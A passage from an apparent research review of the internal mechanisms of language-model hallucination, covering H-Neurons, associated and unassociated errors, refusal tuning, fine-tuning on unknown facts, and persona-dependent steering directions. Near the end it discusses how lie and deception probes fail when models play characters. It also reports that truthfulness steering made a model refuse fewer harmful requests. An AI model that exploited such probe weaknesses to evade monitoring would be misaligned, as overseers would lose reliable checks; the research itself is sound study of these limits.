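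- When the researchers repeated the search on resampled data, the overlap between two runs (neurons found by both, divided by neurons found by either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69.
- A classifier that spreads its weight over correlated neurons, instead of choosing among them, ranked at most a quarter of the H-Neurons among its top picks.

The neurons found with different question sets also overlapped only partly. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. Four shared neurons is still far more than expected by chance when each search picks about ten from 348,160.

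Hallucinations on two datasets can have the same cause even when the searches select different neurons. The searches on BioASQ and NQ-Open selected no neurons in common, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open detected false answers on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809. This could happen if both searches drew from the same large group of correlated neurons, because different members of the group could detect the same thing.

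The evidence that the neurons control behaviour as a group is weaker. Cavus and colleagues switched them off, doubled them, and compared the effects with those of changing random neurons in the same layers.

| Accuracy | Unchanged | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

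Both drops in accuracy from switching off the H-Neurons were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation of a causal effect. However, the effect is small, and if these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. In MedGemma, switching off the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the H-Neurons did.

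The compliance reading could still be right, because the scoring treated abstentions as wrong, so a model that became less willing to guess would lose accuracy. The same rule affected the search for neurons, since a question on which the model abstained ten times counted as hallucinated. Some of the selected neurons could therefore indicate abstention, which Gao and colleagues had deliberately excluded.

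### Wrong answers to very different tasks

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found much less transfer. They trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on a different kind. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons.

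Their tasks were far more varied than three sets of factual questions, and included classifying the sentiment of financial news, spotting vulnerable code and making moral judgements. A model that labels a neutral sentence "positive" has made an error, but it hasn't invented a fact. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of about 0.7. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both need structured reasoning, but both tests were also multiple-choice, so the classifiers could have relied on the format.

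Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons in three models by factors from 0 to 3. Switching them off changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. This is compatible with the rise in compliance that Gao and colleagues saw, since the two studies measured different behaviours. The small change suggests that neurons that predict false answers, and may make a model more compliant, have little influence on how often its answers are false.

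### Fabrication and harmful compliance can move in opposite directions

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that steering Llama-3-8B toward truthful answers made it refuse fewer harmful requests. If hallucination were simply compliance, the steering should have made it refuse more. They attribute the result to attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. Their direction came from training the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, which mostly tests popular misconceptions, so it may have little to do with made-up names.

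Declining to answer also has more than one internal cause. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 sets of requests that a model should decline. Removing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals of those requests, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as questions with no definite answer. Removing a direction built from all 11 sets suppressed every type of refusal. A steering vector that contains this shared component could therefore increase both fabrication and harmful compliance, while one without it could increase only fabrication.

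### Wrong answers that resemble correct recall

The compliance reading concerns why a model answers at all, whereas the association reading concerns where the answer comes from. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the association reading with two errors. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" might say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu.

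The researchers call the Portland type an unassociated hallucination and the Chicago type an associated one. To tell them apart, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the answer "Chicago" depends on the name, blocking the name should make that answer much less likely. They counted a false answer as associated if blocking the name changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer.

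Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata correctly. This test classified 1,406 of its errors as associated hallucinations and 7,381 as unassociated, so about 16% of its errors were of the Chicago type. The threshold, the average for correct answers, is strict. Many correct answers must fall below it, so some errors in the unassociated group probably drew on the subject too.

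Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked much like correct recall. By construction, both depend on attention to the name, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, but other measurements agreed:

- **Strength of the subject's vector.** For associated hallucinations, it was about as long as for correct answers. For unassociated ones, it was about 5% shorter in the middle layers.
- **Variety before the answer.** By layer 25, the activations at the last token of different prompts had an average cosine of about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated hallucinations. For unassociated hallucinations it was about 0.5. The model had added little about each particular subject, so its activations stayed closer together.
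- **Concentration of probability.** Associated hallucinations and correct answers both tended to put most of the probability on a few tokens, while unassociated hallucinations spread it more widely.

As a result, detectors were worse at identifying associated hallucinations. A probe on the last token separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for associated ones. When the detector used the probability of the answer token instead, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

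Associated hallucinations were also more common for popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. They accounted for 1% of all answers in the least popular group and 14% in the most popular, while unassociated hallucinations fell from 94% to 34%. Most errors in the most popular group were still unassociated, but nearly three in ten were associated hallucinations, which detectors tend to miss.

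### Teaching a model to abstain on both kinds

Refusal tuning, which in this case trains a model to abstain, ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each answer with an abstention, and on 1,000 correct answers that they left unchanged. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each type. The model abstained on:

- 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations
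- 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations
- 29.5% of those it had answered correctly

The training therefore did not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. It made the model abstain on both about equally often and eliminated nearly a third of the correct answers.

Even when trained directly on associated hallucinations, the model abstained on only 33% of new questions of that type and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues argue that associated hallucinations vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern.

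### Why familiarity features miss the Chicago error

Features that track known entities respond to the name, and in the Chicago error the name is familiar. The prompts "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" both begin with his name. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at the last token of the name are identical for both prompts. No feature measured at that token can distinguish a correct "Chicago" from a false one.

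A feature measured at the end of the prompt might do better. The AUROC of 0.69 there suggests some useful information is present, though the probe could also be using differences between question types.

Steering has the same limitation. Making Obama seem less familiar to the model might lead it to abstain, but this would suppress the true answer about his studies along with the false one about his birth. Familiarity and association can also together cause a false answer, as they may have when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's famous paper.

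### Knowledge that the model has but does not use

A model can give a false answer even when it has encoded the true one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) that leading models encode nearly all the facts in their benchmark but often fail to recall them. Letting a model reason before it answers recovered a substantial share of these facts. *HACK* (2025) also treats answers that conflict with what a model knows as a separate type of hallucination.

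A practical way to look for such cases is to rephrase the question in several ways and check whether any version brings out the right answer. Kim and colleagues describe errors that can be corrected this way as semantic illusions. They re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, and the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on errors that no rephrasing corrects.

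However, their test can count lucky guesses as knowledge. A model with a 5% chance of guessing a country correctly on each attempt has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts. This matters because the questions labelled as semantic illusions usually had low success rates, with a median of 17% of 30 phrasings for the Gemma model and 13% for the Llama one.

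### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training can also make a model lose access to facts it has already learned. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on question-and-answer pairs. For each model, they prepared seven training sets of equal size, with the share of facts new to the model ranging from 0% to 100%. The more new facts a model trained on, the fewer test questions it answered correctly, and longer training made this worse. None of the models had learned to abstain, so their errors were fluent false answers.

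To find features linked to the decline, the researchers ran each fine-tuned model's middle-layer activations through an SAE. They kept the latents whose average activity, in all 1,000 resamplings of the data, rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. This left 160 to 713 candidates for each direction of change. They then steered the worst-performing version of each model with one latent at a time.

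| Model | Accuracy after training on known facts | After training on unknown facts | With the best single latent | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 38% |

The last column follows from the other three. Changing latents that had shown no trend mostly lowered accuracy. These changes did turn some wrong answers into right ones, which the steering in *Detection Without Correction* never did.

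The version trained on known facts also got 72% to 87% of the recovered facts right. That version answered only about a third of questions correctly, so the overlap is much larger than chance would produce, although easy questions would account for some of it. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that training on unknown facts partly blocks access to stored knowledge without erasing it.

Two details weaken the idea that steering reopened the blocked route. In Llama and Mistral, the best latent had become less active as the share of unknown facts grew, and the helpful steering reduced its activity even further. So steering continued the change that accompanied the damage instead of reversing it. The gains also came largely from questions about countries and capitals, and two of Llama's most effective latents respond to places. Steering may have helped partly by making the model more likely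 to name a country, which would sometimes be correct. The paper does not call these directions the mechanism of forgetting.

The most relevant result for steering toward fabrication comes from a broader direction, the average difference in SAE activity between the versions trained on unknown facts and those trained on known facts. In all three models, subtracting this direction raised accuracy and adding it lowered accuracy. These models always answer, so the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on a change in abstention. The result fits none of the four readings well and suggests a fifth, in which the model loses access to the right answer.

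### The same trait in a different character

*Persona vectors*, a method from Anthropic, treats hallucination as a character trait and builds one direction for each trait. But a trait may not have a single direction.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness while prompts assigned the model different personas. The direction for a given trait changed materially with the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas and corresponded to differences in how well the directions worked for steering and detection.

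If this holds for hallucination, a direction built from a default assistant could work less well once the model plays a novelist or a historical figure. Testing only the default assistant would then overestimate how reliably the direction controls fabrication. It would also be hard to say that even one model has a single hallucination direction. But assertiveness is a matter of manner, and the model's familiarity with a name might vary less across personas.

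A model can play a different character without changing what it internally represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested models playing historical figures such as Darwin in 1882, who could not have known about DNA. Prompts and light fine-tuning made the models speak in character but barely shifted their internal representation of truth. Deeper character training did shift it, most clearly in the larger model. By analogy, a model prompted to play a fabricator might still represent its inventions as false, while one trained into the role might not.

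Measuring this is difficult because probes can fail when a model plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception on models playing characters with false beliefs. Many failed, and each failed at least one further test for misleading correlations. If a probe stops detecting a fabrication under a new persona, the cause may therefore be a weakness in the probe rather than a change in the model's knowledge.

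### Separating the readings in one experiment

Researchers have mostly tested these explanations on different models with different directions, so disagreements between studies are hard to interpret. A more direct experiment would apply one direction that makes a model fabricate, such as the familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B, at the same strength to four sets of prompts: made-up names, harmful requests, well-known people with a tempting wrong answer, and easy facts.

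If the results differed only for made-up names, that would favour the familiarity reading. More harmful answers would point to compliance, and invented details added to easy facts would point to a character. More answers like "Chicago" would suggest that the direction strengthens associations. Repeating the test under several personas would show whether the result depends on the role, and repeating it with random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect is general damage.
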